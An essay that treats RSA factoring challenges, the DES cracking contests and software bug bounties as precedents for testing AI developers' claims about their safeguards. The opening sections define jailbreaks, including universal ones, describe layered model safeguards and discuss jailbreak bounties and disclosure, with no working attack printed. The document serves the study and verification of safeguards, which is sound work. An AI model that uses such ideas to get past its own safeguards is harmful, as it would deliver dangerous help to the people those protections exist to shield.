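# Cryptographic Cracking Challenges and Software Bug Bounties as Precedents for AI Safeguard Claims

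## What a public challenge is meant to show

A public security challenge offers money or credit to anyone who can break a specified target under published rules. Cryptographers have posted numbers to factor and messages to decrypt, and software makers pay for reports of flaws in browsers and phones. More recently, AI companies have begun paying outsiders to try to get forbidden help from a model, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and they cite the results as evidence that their protections hold. The record of the older challenges goes back decades, includes some results that embarrassed the sponsors, and offers a way to judge the value of the newer ones.

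### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from giving harmful help, and developers combine several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers around Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities: training that makes the model refuse, classifiers (separate AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful), and offline detection, which looks for abuse after the fact. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a four-layer plan from October 2024 on its policy page (2026). Access controls fit the protection to the customer, and classifiers score an answer while the model is still writing it. The third layer is slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth is a rapid-response procedure for patching newly discovered holes, and the plan lists a bug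 bounty as one way to find them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains, and non-universal if it works for only one prompt or a few. The difference matters because a person trying to build a weapon needs answers to a long series of questions. There is no common standard for how many requests, or which ones, a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, and each programme that offers a prize for one sets its own test.

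CNAS would also grade jailbreaks by depth (whether the method works for one exchange, a long conversation, or hours of independent work by the model), by how dangerous the unlocked material is, and by how many people could obtain or repeat the method. A jailbreak can rank high on one of these and low on the rest, so readers learn very little from hearing only that someone has jailbroken a model.

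Nobody expects people to stop finding jailbreaks. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, but what it learns is an approximation, so it will answer some harmful requests. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it tried, though universal jailbreaks took it longer to find than before. Developers can make safeguards more cautious, but this produces more false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

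### Why developers make claims about safeguards

Leading developers have adopted policies that allow them to release a capable model only with adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI also committed to "show externally" that the safeguards suffice. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed the company to deploy a model that passed certain thresholds only with a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3. When Anthropic (2026) announced a full rewrite in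 February, it described the policy as a voluntary framework. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models.

A developer that wants to release a strong model has to assert that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice of 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model and was pausing any internal work on it that did not meet new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September the company placed Astra at the Critical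 level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

That declaration is a safeguard claim, a public statement by a developer about how well its safeguards resist deliberate attack. To support it, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and judged the result, and it did not state a minimum score for release in that post. It promised more detail in the document that accompanies the release, but readers of the post had no way to check the claim.

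### Why nobody can prove the absence of an attack

Testing cannot prove that no attack on a system exists. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but years without one do not show that it is secure, because an attack may still come. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which establishes neither that the password is safe nor that it is unsafe. Even the prediction that somebody will guess it cannot be proved false unless it includes a date.

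The second part of Herley's argument distinguishes claims that a security measure is sufficient from claims that it is necessary. A single counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency, such as "these filters stop attacks of this kind". Refuting a claim of necessity, such as "without these filters the model would be unsafe", would require showing that a model without the filters is secure, which nobody can observe. Developers' release claims are mostly claims of sufficiency, so attackers can test them. A challenge can therefore show that a filter failed, but never that it was superfluous. Herley's complaint is that defences accumulate because no observation could justify removing one.

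Cryptographers do have proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions about what an attacker cannot do. In Herley's example, the Diffie–Hellman method for agreeing on a secret key is secure if a certain computation is as hard as people think. If that assumption is wrong, a successful attack will reveal the error. Safeguards that a model has learned from examples lack even such a conditional proof.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating security claims as the philosopher Karl Popper treated scientific theories, which advance when somebody finds a counterexample and the theorist has to repair the theory. In a public challenge, the defender organises the search for counterexamples by making a claim, paying strangers to refute it and reporting what happened. A successful attack shows that the claim was false. If nobody succeeds, the result shows only that these participants did not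 get in with the access, time and reward they were offered. This gives some information about how much time, money, computing or skill a successful attack takes, but it may be poor information because strong attackers may not have bothered to enter, a complaint that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made about cracking contests in the 1990s.

### Three designs

A cracking challenge offers a prize for breaking one named target, such as a large number to factor. The sponsor publishes the target and waits, for years if necessary. No judge is needed, because anyone can check a winning entry by multiplying the factors. Cryptography suits this design because of the principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces this idea to an 1883 article by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, and Claude Shannon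 shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Companies that sell access to closed AI models depart from this principle because they keep the models' internal parameters secret, and some of the models' resistance to outside attacks may come from that secrecy.

In a timed contest, attackers work on a set of targets for a fixed period. The result is dated and applies to specific product versions. The deadline provides the time interval that Herley found missing from most security claims, though it also favours attackers who can prepare in advance or work fast.

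A standing bounty has no closing date, and its main purpose is to get flaws fixed. The company publishes a scope, which lists the systems open to testing and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds such a flaw describes how to reproduce it, the company's staff do so, and the company pays according to severity. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied the practice in 2023, estimated that bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. It also cited figures from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, showing that the 22 top earners had each made more than $1 million. A standing bounty doesn't produce a final judgement of the product, and a steady flow of reports may reflect bad software or merely generous payments.

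### How the idea reached AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers could make claims that others can verify, made an influential early proposal. It argued that people outside a company had too little incentive to look for faults in its systems, and recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". It expected the extra scrutiny to make it more likely that someone would verify or refute a developer's claims. It also cautioned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance, and that the analogy with software was imperfect. Security researchers had worked out norms for handling zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists yet), while AI had nothing comparable. Some AI faults might have no ready fix, but a company might still pay to learn about them so that it could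 warn its users.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2022 with its ChatGPT Feedback Contest. According to Rethink Priorities, the contest drew about 1,500 entries, and an internal panel awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using OpenAI's models. The judging criteria included novelty and how much an entry helped OpenAI understand risks. OpenAI did not release the entries. One researcher thought the company had learned nothing valuable from them and blamed the contest's design.

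Rethink Priorities still thought bounties were worth trying, at a cost of $50,000 to $500,000 each. In its preferred version, an independent body would do the judging instead of the developer. That body would define dangerous behaviour in advance and pay up to $1 million to anyone who elicited it from a public model. Rethink Priorities expected AI bounties to do less good than software bounties because developers cannot fix a model as quickly as they can fix a program.

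By September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had launched bounties for getting past safeguards, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute thought such bounties could help. Reporting arrangements are still uneven. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that three let the reporter stay anonymous and nine allowed public disclosure. Programmes also differ in what they cover. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who discover a jailbreak still have no safe and reliable way to tell the company.

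### Claims that can fail

The ChatGPT contest may have been useful for collecting suggestions, but it was flawed as a test because no entry could have counted against anything OpenAI had claimed. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. In a challenge, the sponsor specifies that observation, called the failure condition, before testing starts. Precommitment means publishing the failure condition, the judge and the consequence before anyone tries to break the target. Without it, a sponsor embarrassed by a successful attack can decide afterwards that the attack fell outside the rules.

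Suppose a developer announces that its model has "industry-leading protection against biological misuse". No event would contradict that. An equally invented replacement might run:

> From 1 to 30 March, 100 outside testers with ordinary paid accounts will try to make the model answer ten sealed questions, using one technique for all ten. Three named biologists who do not work for us will grade the answers. If any tester obtains eight correct answers, our safeguards have failed. We will announce it within a week and suspend the model's biology features until the graders confirm a fix.

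The statement is specific enough that critics and the developer's own staff can dispute every number in it. Ten questions may be too few, for example, and a month is short. The statement also omits false positives, so a model that refused all questions about biology would pass.

Three questions bring out how much any given challenge established, whether the target was a cipher, a browser or a chatbot.

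Anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the factors, but somebody must judge whether a jailbroken model's answer was harmful, complete and correct. That judge is often an employee of the company being tested.

A winning entry sets an upper limit on the cost of an attack, at least for people with the winner's skills, because the attack cost no more than the winner spent. An unclaimed prize suggests a minimum cost, but only weakly, since capable attackers may have found the reward too small or the rules too restrictive, or may have had a better buyer.

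Engineers inside a company can learn from a report that nobody else sees. For a challenge to change how much customers, rival researchers and governments trust a system, they need the rules, the result and some reason to think the judge was fair. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that even a publicly advertised bounty may keep its submissions private, and that it provides little assurance without explicit policies for handling them. Rethink Priorities added that a bounty with a secrecy rule can make matters worse by paying people to keep quiet about dangers they would otherwise have published.

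## The RSA factoring challenge, 1991 to 2026

RSA is an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. Each user has a public key, which contains a large number N, and a private key. The user makes N by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it, and anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private key. RSA is therefore secure only as long as nobody can get from N back to its primes. (Nobody has proved that an attacker must factor N, so there may be some other way in.)

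Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. Checking that the factors are 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication. The difference in effort grows enormously with the size of the number. The same search on a 260-digit number would run through more than 10^120 primes, while a laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

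### An estimate of 40 quadrillion years

Martin Gardner's August 1977 column in Scientific American gave the first public description of RSA and offered the first prize, $100 to anyone who could read a message that the inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. The column also reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and a very fast computer.

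In April 1994, 17 years after RSA-129 was published, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced its factors. About 600 volunteers had lent them some 1,600 machines over eight months. The decrypted message read "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage".

Faster computers explain only a small part of the error. Mathematicians had since found better factoring methods, including the quadratic sieve, which the 1994 team used, and the internet let strangers divide the work. But the estimate was also too high by the standards of its own time. When the inventors published their full paper in 1978, they based their estimates on a faster method by Richard Schroeppel and calculated that factoring a 200-digit number would take 3.8 billion years, far less than the figure Gardner had published for a much smaller number. A team factored a 200-digit number in 2005.

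The challenge had worked well because it had a clear failure condition and everyone could see when somebody met it. The estimate printed beside it was an opinion about how much effort factoring the number would take, and the contest didn't test that opinion until someone factored it.

### A ladder of numbers

In 1991, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* recounts, the RSA inventors' company published a series of numbers with cash prizes for factoring them. The list ran from RSA-100 to RSA-500 in steps of ten decimal digits. Lenstra factored RSA-100 within about two weeks. In 2001 the company added eight numbers named by their length in bits (binary digits), with prizes that rose from $10,000 for RSA-576 to $200,000 for RSA-2048. Because the two sets are named differently, RSA-768 (768 bits) is smaller than RSA-240 (240 decimal digits,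 or 795 bits).

The company said that nobody, including its own staff, knew the answers to the second set. By its account, it generated the primes on a laptop with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive. Outsiders had to take that on trust. Anyone who had kept a copy of the primes could have announced the correct factors without computing them, which would have given a false idea of how much computation factoring takes.

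Fixing the list in advance also prevented the sponsor from choosing an easier or harder target after seeing how attackers were doing. Bruce Schneier, who thought little of most cracking contests, considered these fair.

A successful entry showed that RSA keys of one size were too short, not that RSA itself was unsound. Users could respond by choosing longer keys, so the company could tolerate a steady run of failures. Most of the challenge's value came from those failures, because factoring a series of numbers of different sizes shows how fast the required computing grows with size. The unclaimed $200,000 prize for RSA-2048 is weaker evidence, because it is far too small to pay for the computing that known methods require.

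The company ended the prizes in 2007. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* quotes the company's explanation that the industry now understood the strength of common algorithms much better. Only two of the eight prizes had been won, for RSA-576 and RSA-640. Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues factored RSA-768 in December 2009, too late for the $50,000 prize that Scientific American reports it once carried. People kept working on the list because a shared set of targets let them compare their methods.

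### What the records cost

The large records since the late 1990s all used the number field sieve, the fastest published method for numbers of this kind. It searches for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. The search is short for a small number such as 8,633, which equals 93² − 4². A difference of two squares always splits into a product, in this case (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) = 89 × 97. When N is very large, such a pair is too hard to find directly, so the program builds one from partial relations. It first chooses polynomials that make useful relations more common. Sieving then collects billions of them, and a huge matrix calculation finds a combination that produces the two squares.

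Sieving takes most of the computing time. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Schneier's blog, reports that factoring RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Sieving used 2,450 of these, and the matrix step used the other 250. Tens of thousands of machines shared the work and finished in a few months.

The table lists the main results with the effort reported by the solvers or in later accounts. The older unit, the MIPS-year, is the work a machine does in a year at a million instructions per second.

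| Year | Number | Decimal digits | Bits | Reported computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | 426 | about 5,000 MIPS-years |
| 1999 | RSA-155 | 155 | 512 | about 8,000 MIPS-years |
| 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 | 663 | about 75 years on one 2.2 GHz processor |
| 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | 768 | about 2,000 years on one 2.2 GHz core |
| 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | 795 | about 900 core-years |
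| 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | about 2,700 core-years |
| 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | about 30 GPU-years |

The figures in the last column are not on a single scale, because the units change with the hardware. A GPU (graphics processor) performs many calculations at once, so a GPU-year covers far more sieving than a core-year. The units for RSA-768 and RSA-240 are similar, but the team that factored RSA-240, the larger number, reported less than half the effort, because processors and software had both improved in the ten years between them.

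The solvers reported their own effort figures and could have overstated or understated them. The RSA-250 team used the open-source program CADO-NFS, so others could at least rerun parts of the calculation to check whether the reported total was plausible.

### Two records in sixteen days

RSA-250 held the record for six years. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Readers could confirm this by dividing. Lu did not explain how he found the number, apart from a remark about "good old paper and pencil" that Scientific American suspected was a joke.

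For six days, outsiders knew that RSA-260 had been factored but not how much computation it had taken. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". This was a sensible estimate, but it assumed that Lu had used the known method. He cannot have sampled primes at random and tried dividing by each, as the magazine supposed, because there are too many primes. Reports conflicted on whether AI had played any part.

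The 130 digits did not show whether Lu had simply spent a lot of money on the number field sieve or had found a much better algorithm. That question mattered more than the factors themselves, because a much better algorithm might have put keys of every length at risk, while an expensive run of the sieve gave owners of longer keys nothing new to worry about.

Lu published a technical account on 9 September. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language summary of it, reports that he had used the number field sieve after all, with a heavily modified version of CADO-NFS that moved the demanding stages onto GPUs. Cognition's Devin AI coding agents helped write and tune the code and organise the runs. The calculation used about 4,900 GPU-days: 643 to choose the polynomials, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the matrix. It finished about two weeks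 after the main run began. Lu estimated that sieving cost about a tenth as much as in the best earlier public work.

He valued the computing at about $414,000, but also wrote that the job had run on spare capacity at no marginal cost, so apart from electricity, the company spent much less. Neither figure includes the engineering work. An outsider renting the same machines would pay something like the higher figure, but could follow the published account. The cost of even a well-documented break can therefore vary with who is attacking and what they already own.

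On 19 September Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) credits Weis "with Claude" and prints both 135-digit factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, too, used idle GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) adds that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

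RSA-896 once carried a $75,000 prize. Lu's figures imply a price of about $84 per GPU-day. If Weis's processors were comparable, renting 30 GPU-years would have cost about $900,000, about twelve times the prize. A solver paying market rates would have lost money even with the improved software of 2026.

### From records to key lengths

Users of RSA want to know about sizes that nobody has factored. For those, cryptographers scale up from the records with a formula for the running time of the number field sieve. Leaving out a correction that shrinks as N grows, the number of steps is roughly

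exp( 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse, and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The computation required grows faster than any fixed power of the key's length, but more slowly than if each added bit doubled it.

The formula does not give a time in years, because it leaves out how long a step takes on a given machine. It is more useful for comparing two sizes. Starting from RSA-896, the extrapolation to a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, goes like this:

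1. For 896 bits, ln N is 896 × 0.6931, or about 621. Its cube root is 8.53. The logarithm of 621 is 6.43, and raising that to the power 2/3 gives 3.46. Multiplying 1.923 × 8.53 × 3.46 gives about 56.7.
2. For 2,048 bits, ln N is about 1,420 and the same steps give 81.0.
3. The difference is 24.3, and exp(24.3) is about 35 billion. A 2,048-bit key should take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.
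4. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, that comes to about a trillion GPU-years.

*Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, gives the same result but warns that its estimate leaves out memory limits and the difficulty of the matrix stage. At Lu's prices, a trillion GPU-years would cost some 30 quadrillion dollars, hundreds of times the world's annual output. But the formula makes a 1,024-bit key only about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, which comes to 900 GPU-years. That would cost less than $30 million, which governments and large technology companies can afford.

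The formula predicts the change in effort between neighbouring records fairly well in two cases and badly in a third. It predicts that RSA-768 should take about 28 times the work of RSA-200, and the reported figures differ by a factor of 27. It predicts a factor of 2.7 from RSA-240 to RSA-250, and the team that did both calculations reported 3. But from RSA-768 to RSA-240, the predicted effort more than doubles, while the reported effort fell by half. The formula describes how the work grows with size when technology is fixed, whereas each new record also reflects advances in technology since the previous one.

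That is why the records were useful to the people who set key lengths. "Achieving computational records regularly is necessary to update cryptographic security parameters", Nadia Heninger, another member of the RSA-250 team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The procedure is to take the computing time measured for the latest record, scale it to larger sizes with the formula, and add a margin for the years a key must stay safe. In 2001 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul set out such a procedure in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, with assumptions about how quickly computers and factoring methods would improve.

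RSA-155, factored in 1999, has 512 bits, a length that many online shops then used to protect payments. Factoring it showed that keys of that length were too short, without anyone having to break into a shop.

Recommendations usually express the result as a security level. A level of 112 bits means that an attack takes about as much work as trying 2^112 keys, and NIST, the US standards agency, assigns this level to 2,048-bit RSA. *New RSA number factored*, a post about RSA-260 on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, puts the same key at 107 bits, so the two estimates of the work differ by a factor of 32. A recommendation needs a wide margin when competent estimates differ by that much, and the margin at 2,048 bits is wide enough that the disagreement hardly matters.

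### When the method changes

The extrapolation assumes that attackers will keep using the number field sieve, but no theorem rules out a faster method. The estimate of the sieve's running time long rested on unproved assumptions. In November 2026 Google Research published six AI-generated papers that, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), proved the running time without them. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that this did not make the sieve faster or change the basis for recommended key lengths.

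SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, shows what can happen when somebody finds a new method of attack. Its designers hoped it would resist quantum computers, which could factor large numbers quickly if anyone built one big enough, so they relied instead on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. In 2021 Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design SIKE, set a challenge like RSA's, offering $5,000 for breaking a very small version and $50,000 for breaking a slightly larger one. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto broke the smaller version that year with an improved form of the known search method, using a little under ten core-years of computing and a great deal of storage. Extrapolating from their result suggested that the full-sized versions were safe.

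In early July 2022 NIST kept SIKE under consideration as a possible standard. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke Microsoft's smaller challenge in about four minutes and the larger one in six, on a single processor core. The smallest version intended for real use took about an hour. SIKE's users had to publish extra points on the curves as part of the protocol, and Castryck and Decru saw that a theorem from 1997 let them reconstruct the secret directly from those points, rather than search for it faster. The earlier result had accurately measured how much computation the search method needed, but it did not indicate that an attack like this was possible.

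RSA has been under public scrutiny for much longer than SIKE, which came out of work published in 2011. Long scrutiny by many mathematicians is a reason to expect fewer surprises, though it is hard to say how many fewer. AI has also changed how quickly people can look for weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that a model working with one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

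BigGo Finance reports that in November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cited several sources for a rumour that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a way to factor in polynomial time. The time needed to break an RSA key would then grow only as a fixed power of the key's length, and if that power were small, longer keys would give little protection. Nobody has confirmed the rumour. Early in December, however, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice, which referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing, and advised readers to assume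 that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and withheld the methods. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported the next day that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them.

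Outsiders are therefore worse off than they were in the six days after Lu's post, when they at least had a factor to check. If the weakness does make it practical to factor large RSA numbers, the companies could demonstrate this without revealing the method, by publishing the factors of RSA-1024 or RSA-2048. On 1 December both numbers were still on the list of unsolved challenges at *Is RSA broken?*

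## The DES challenges, 1997 to 1999

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. IBM designed it, the NSA modified it, and banks used it to protect payments. The algorithm is public, but sender and receiver share a secret 56-bit key, which has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values.

In an exhaustive key search, or brute force attack, an attacker who has an encrypted message and some idea of what it contains tries keys one after another until readable text comes out. A thief who tries every setting of a three-wheel combination lock does the same thing, and needs about 500 attempts on average and 1,000 at most. Each bit added to a key doubles the work, so the arithmetic is far simpler than for factoring records. Cryptographers agreed that such a search would work against DES but disagreed about how much it would cost.

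### Estimates on paper

In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a paper design for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists later designs and describes the one by Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research as the most detailed.

In *Efficient DES Key Search*, Wiener (1993) complained about repeated unverifiable claims of how fast a DES key could be found, and responded with a design specified down to individual logic gates. One chip would cost $10.50 and test 50 million keys a second. A $100,000 cabinet would hold 5,760 chips, so ten cabinets costing $1 million would test 2.88 trillion keys a second and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Development would add about $500,000. Wiener had no plans to build the machine.

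The cost mattered because the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. In December 1996 it offered to let companies export products containing DES, but nothing stronger, if they agreed to add "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys, within two years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, argued in *Overview*, the opening chapter of its 1998 book, that this bargain depended on the public believing that DES was secure. Companies had little reason to give up their customers' privacy for the right to sell a cipher that people knew to be weak.

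### The rules

RSA Data Security, the company behind the factoring challenges, announced a DES contest on 2 January 1997. Unlike most sponsors of security contests, RSA wanted someone to win, because it sold encryption products. The company said in its press release, which Baldwin (1997) posted to a mailing list as *RSA Announces New "DES Challenge"*, that it was time to show that better systems were "both required - and available". The programmer Peter Trei had been urging a public attack on DES since the previous summer, also for political reasons. He wrote in *Can we kill single DES?* (Trei, 1996) that it was time to kill single DES, as the government was about to allow exports of 56-bit products.

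On 28 January 1997, RSA posted a message encrypted with DES and offered $10,000 to the first person who sent in the key. It also posted twelve messages encrypted with another cipher, RC5, using keys from 40 to 128 bits long. Entrants knew how each message began. The New York Times (1997) reported that the message in the 56-bit RC5 contest, for example, opened with "The unknown message is:". Only the right key would produce the known opening, so anyone could check a winning entry without having to trust RSA, which had a commercial interest in the outcome.

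Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit RC5 key in three and a half hours, and a group of volunteers found the 48-bit key in 13 days. In *How Exhausting is Exhaustive Search?*, Caronni and Robshaw (1997) noted that the volunteers' combined speed had been doubling about every three days towards the end of the search. They predicted that a similar effort could find a DES key within months.

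RSA changed the prize for the 1998 rounds. The rules, which McLellan (1997), in *DES Challenge II*, circulated, promised a new message at 9 a.m. Pacific time on 13 January and again on 13 July. RSA's software would pick each key at random and then destroy it, so that not even the organisers knew the answer. The prize depended on how the winner's time compared with the previous winner's:

- up to 25% of the previous time: $10,000
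- over 25% and up to 50%: $5,000
- over 50% and up to 75%: $1,000
- anything slower: no prize

RSA set the time to beat at 90 days for the first of these rounds. The 1997 winners had already shown that a DES key could be found, and the contest now tested how quickly someone could do it.

### The volunteers of 1997

The winning group, DESCHALL, was led by Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, with Matt Curtin and Justin Dolske. Volunteers downloaded a program that used their computers' idle time to test blocks of keys. An old 486 PC on a dial-up connection handed out the blocks for most of the contest. Curtin and Dolske (1998), in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, explain that each volunteer's program had to return some data from its calculations so that the server could detect anyone who falsely reported a block as searched.

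DESCHALL found the key on 17 June, 140 days after the contest opened and about four months after the project was announced. Later accounts usually give the time as 96 days. According to the group's data sheet, reproduced in *DESCHALL Press Release* (Gering, 1997), about 78,000 computers took part in all, with about 14,000 on the busiest day. They had tried just under a quarter of the keys, at a peak rate of 7 billion a second. An ordinary 90 MHz Pentium found the right one, though it would have needed about 9,000 years to test every key on its own. The organisers paid its owner $4,000.

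Gering complained that the press release had backfired. It emphasized the size of the effort, and reporters concluded that DES must be secure if breaking it took so much work.

US officials soon made the same argument. On 26 June 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the NSA, told a House committee that it had taken 78,000 computers 96 days to break one message, and disputed a headline that had called DES weak. The figure of 78,000 overstated the effort, since no more than about 14,000 machines worked on any one day. Crowell added that breaking a 64-bit key with the same effort would take 7,000 years. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a DES key, and 256 × 96 days is about 67 years, so he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told the same hearing that his agency lacked the technology to decrypt information by brute force.

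In March 1998 Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that one message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers more than four months, and that "obviously, these kinds of resources are not available to the FBI". This was a roughly accurate description of DESCHALL, which had used office computers because they cost it nothing. But those computers were poorly suited to the task, because DES runs much faster on a chip designed for it than in software. The volunteers had shown one way to find a key, and officials treated the resources it took as the minimum.

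### Thirty-nine days

In the round that opened on 13 January 1998, another volunteer group, distributed.net, found the key in 39 days with tens of thousands of computers. That was 43% of the 90-day baseline, which put the prize at $5,000. The group was unlucky to have to search 88% of the keys. At the same average speed, searching half of them would have taken 22 days.

Even a much faster volunteer effort would have done little to rebut Litt's argument. Diffie pointed out that vast collaborations over the internet "cannot be concealed", so nobody could use one to read a real secret message. To answer the officials, somebody had to crack DES privately and cheaply.

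### The EFF machine

In 1997, EFF started looking into building a machine to crack DES. Co-founder John Gilmore raised the money and led the project. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer who ran Cryptography Research, led the design, and a small company called Advanced Wireless Technologies built the hardware.

The machine, nicknamed Deep Crack, was an ordinary PC connected to an array of custom chips. Each chip held 24 search units, and each unit tested about 2.5 million keys a second. A unit decrypted the first eight characters of the message with one key and checked whether the result could be part of the expected text. If not, as was usually the case, the unit moved on to another key. Otherwise it tried the same key on the next eight characters, and if those also looked right, it stopped so that the PC could check the key. The chips only had to reject nearly all the wrong keys quickly, because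 the PC checked the rest.

The budget was about $210,000, made up of $80,000 for labour and $130,000 for chips and other materials. The true cost was somewhat higher, because volunteers wrote the control software and Kocher's firm donated its time. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, all part-time, for about eighteen months.

Kocher (1999) recalls in *Breaking DES* that defenders of short keys had accused earlier estimates of ignoring failures, heat and development costs. Building the machine answered this objection, which a design on paper could not have done. EFF's team ran into all three problems. The chips ran dangerously hot at full speed, and the machine blew circuit breakers at EFF's headquarters. A manufacturing flaw made many search units unreliable, so the software had to find the bad ones and work around them. At the end, 37,050 of the 41,472 units were in use.

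The critics had been partly right about the cost. Per dollar spent on materials, the machine tested about a quarter as many keys as Wiener had projected for his design five years earlier. EFF had bought a small batch of chips made with a cheap process and used a simple circuit to save on design costs. The fourfold error made little difference because Wiener's estimate was already within the budget of a medium-sized company.

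### Fifty-six hours

RSA posted the next message at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 July 1998, and the machine found the key just after 5 p.m. on Wednesday. The message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". EFF won $10,000 because the search took well under a quarter of 39 days.

EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) gives figures precise enough to check:

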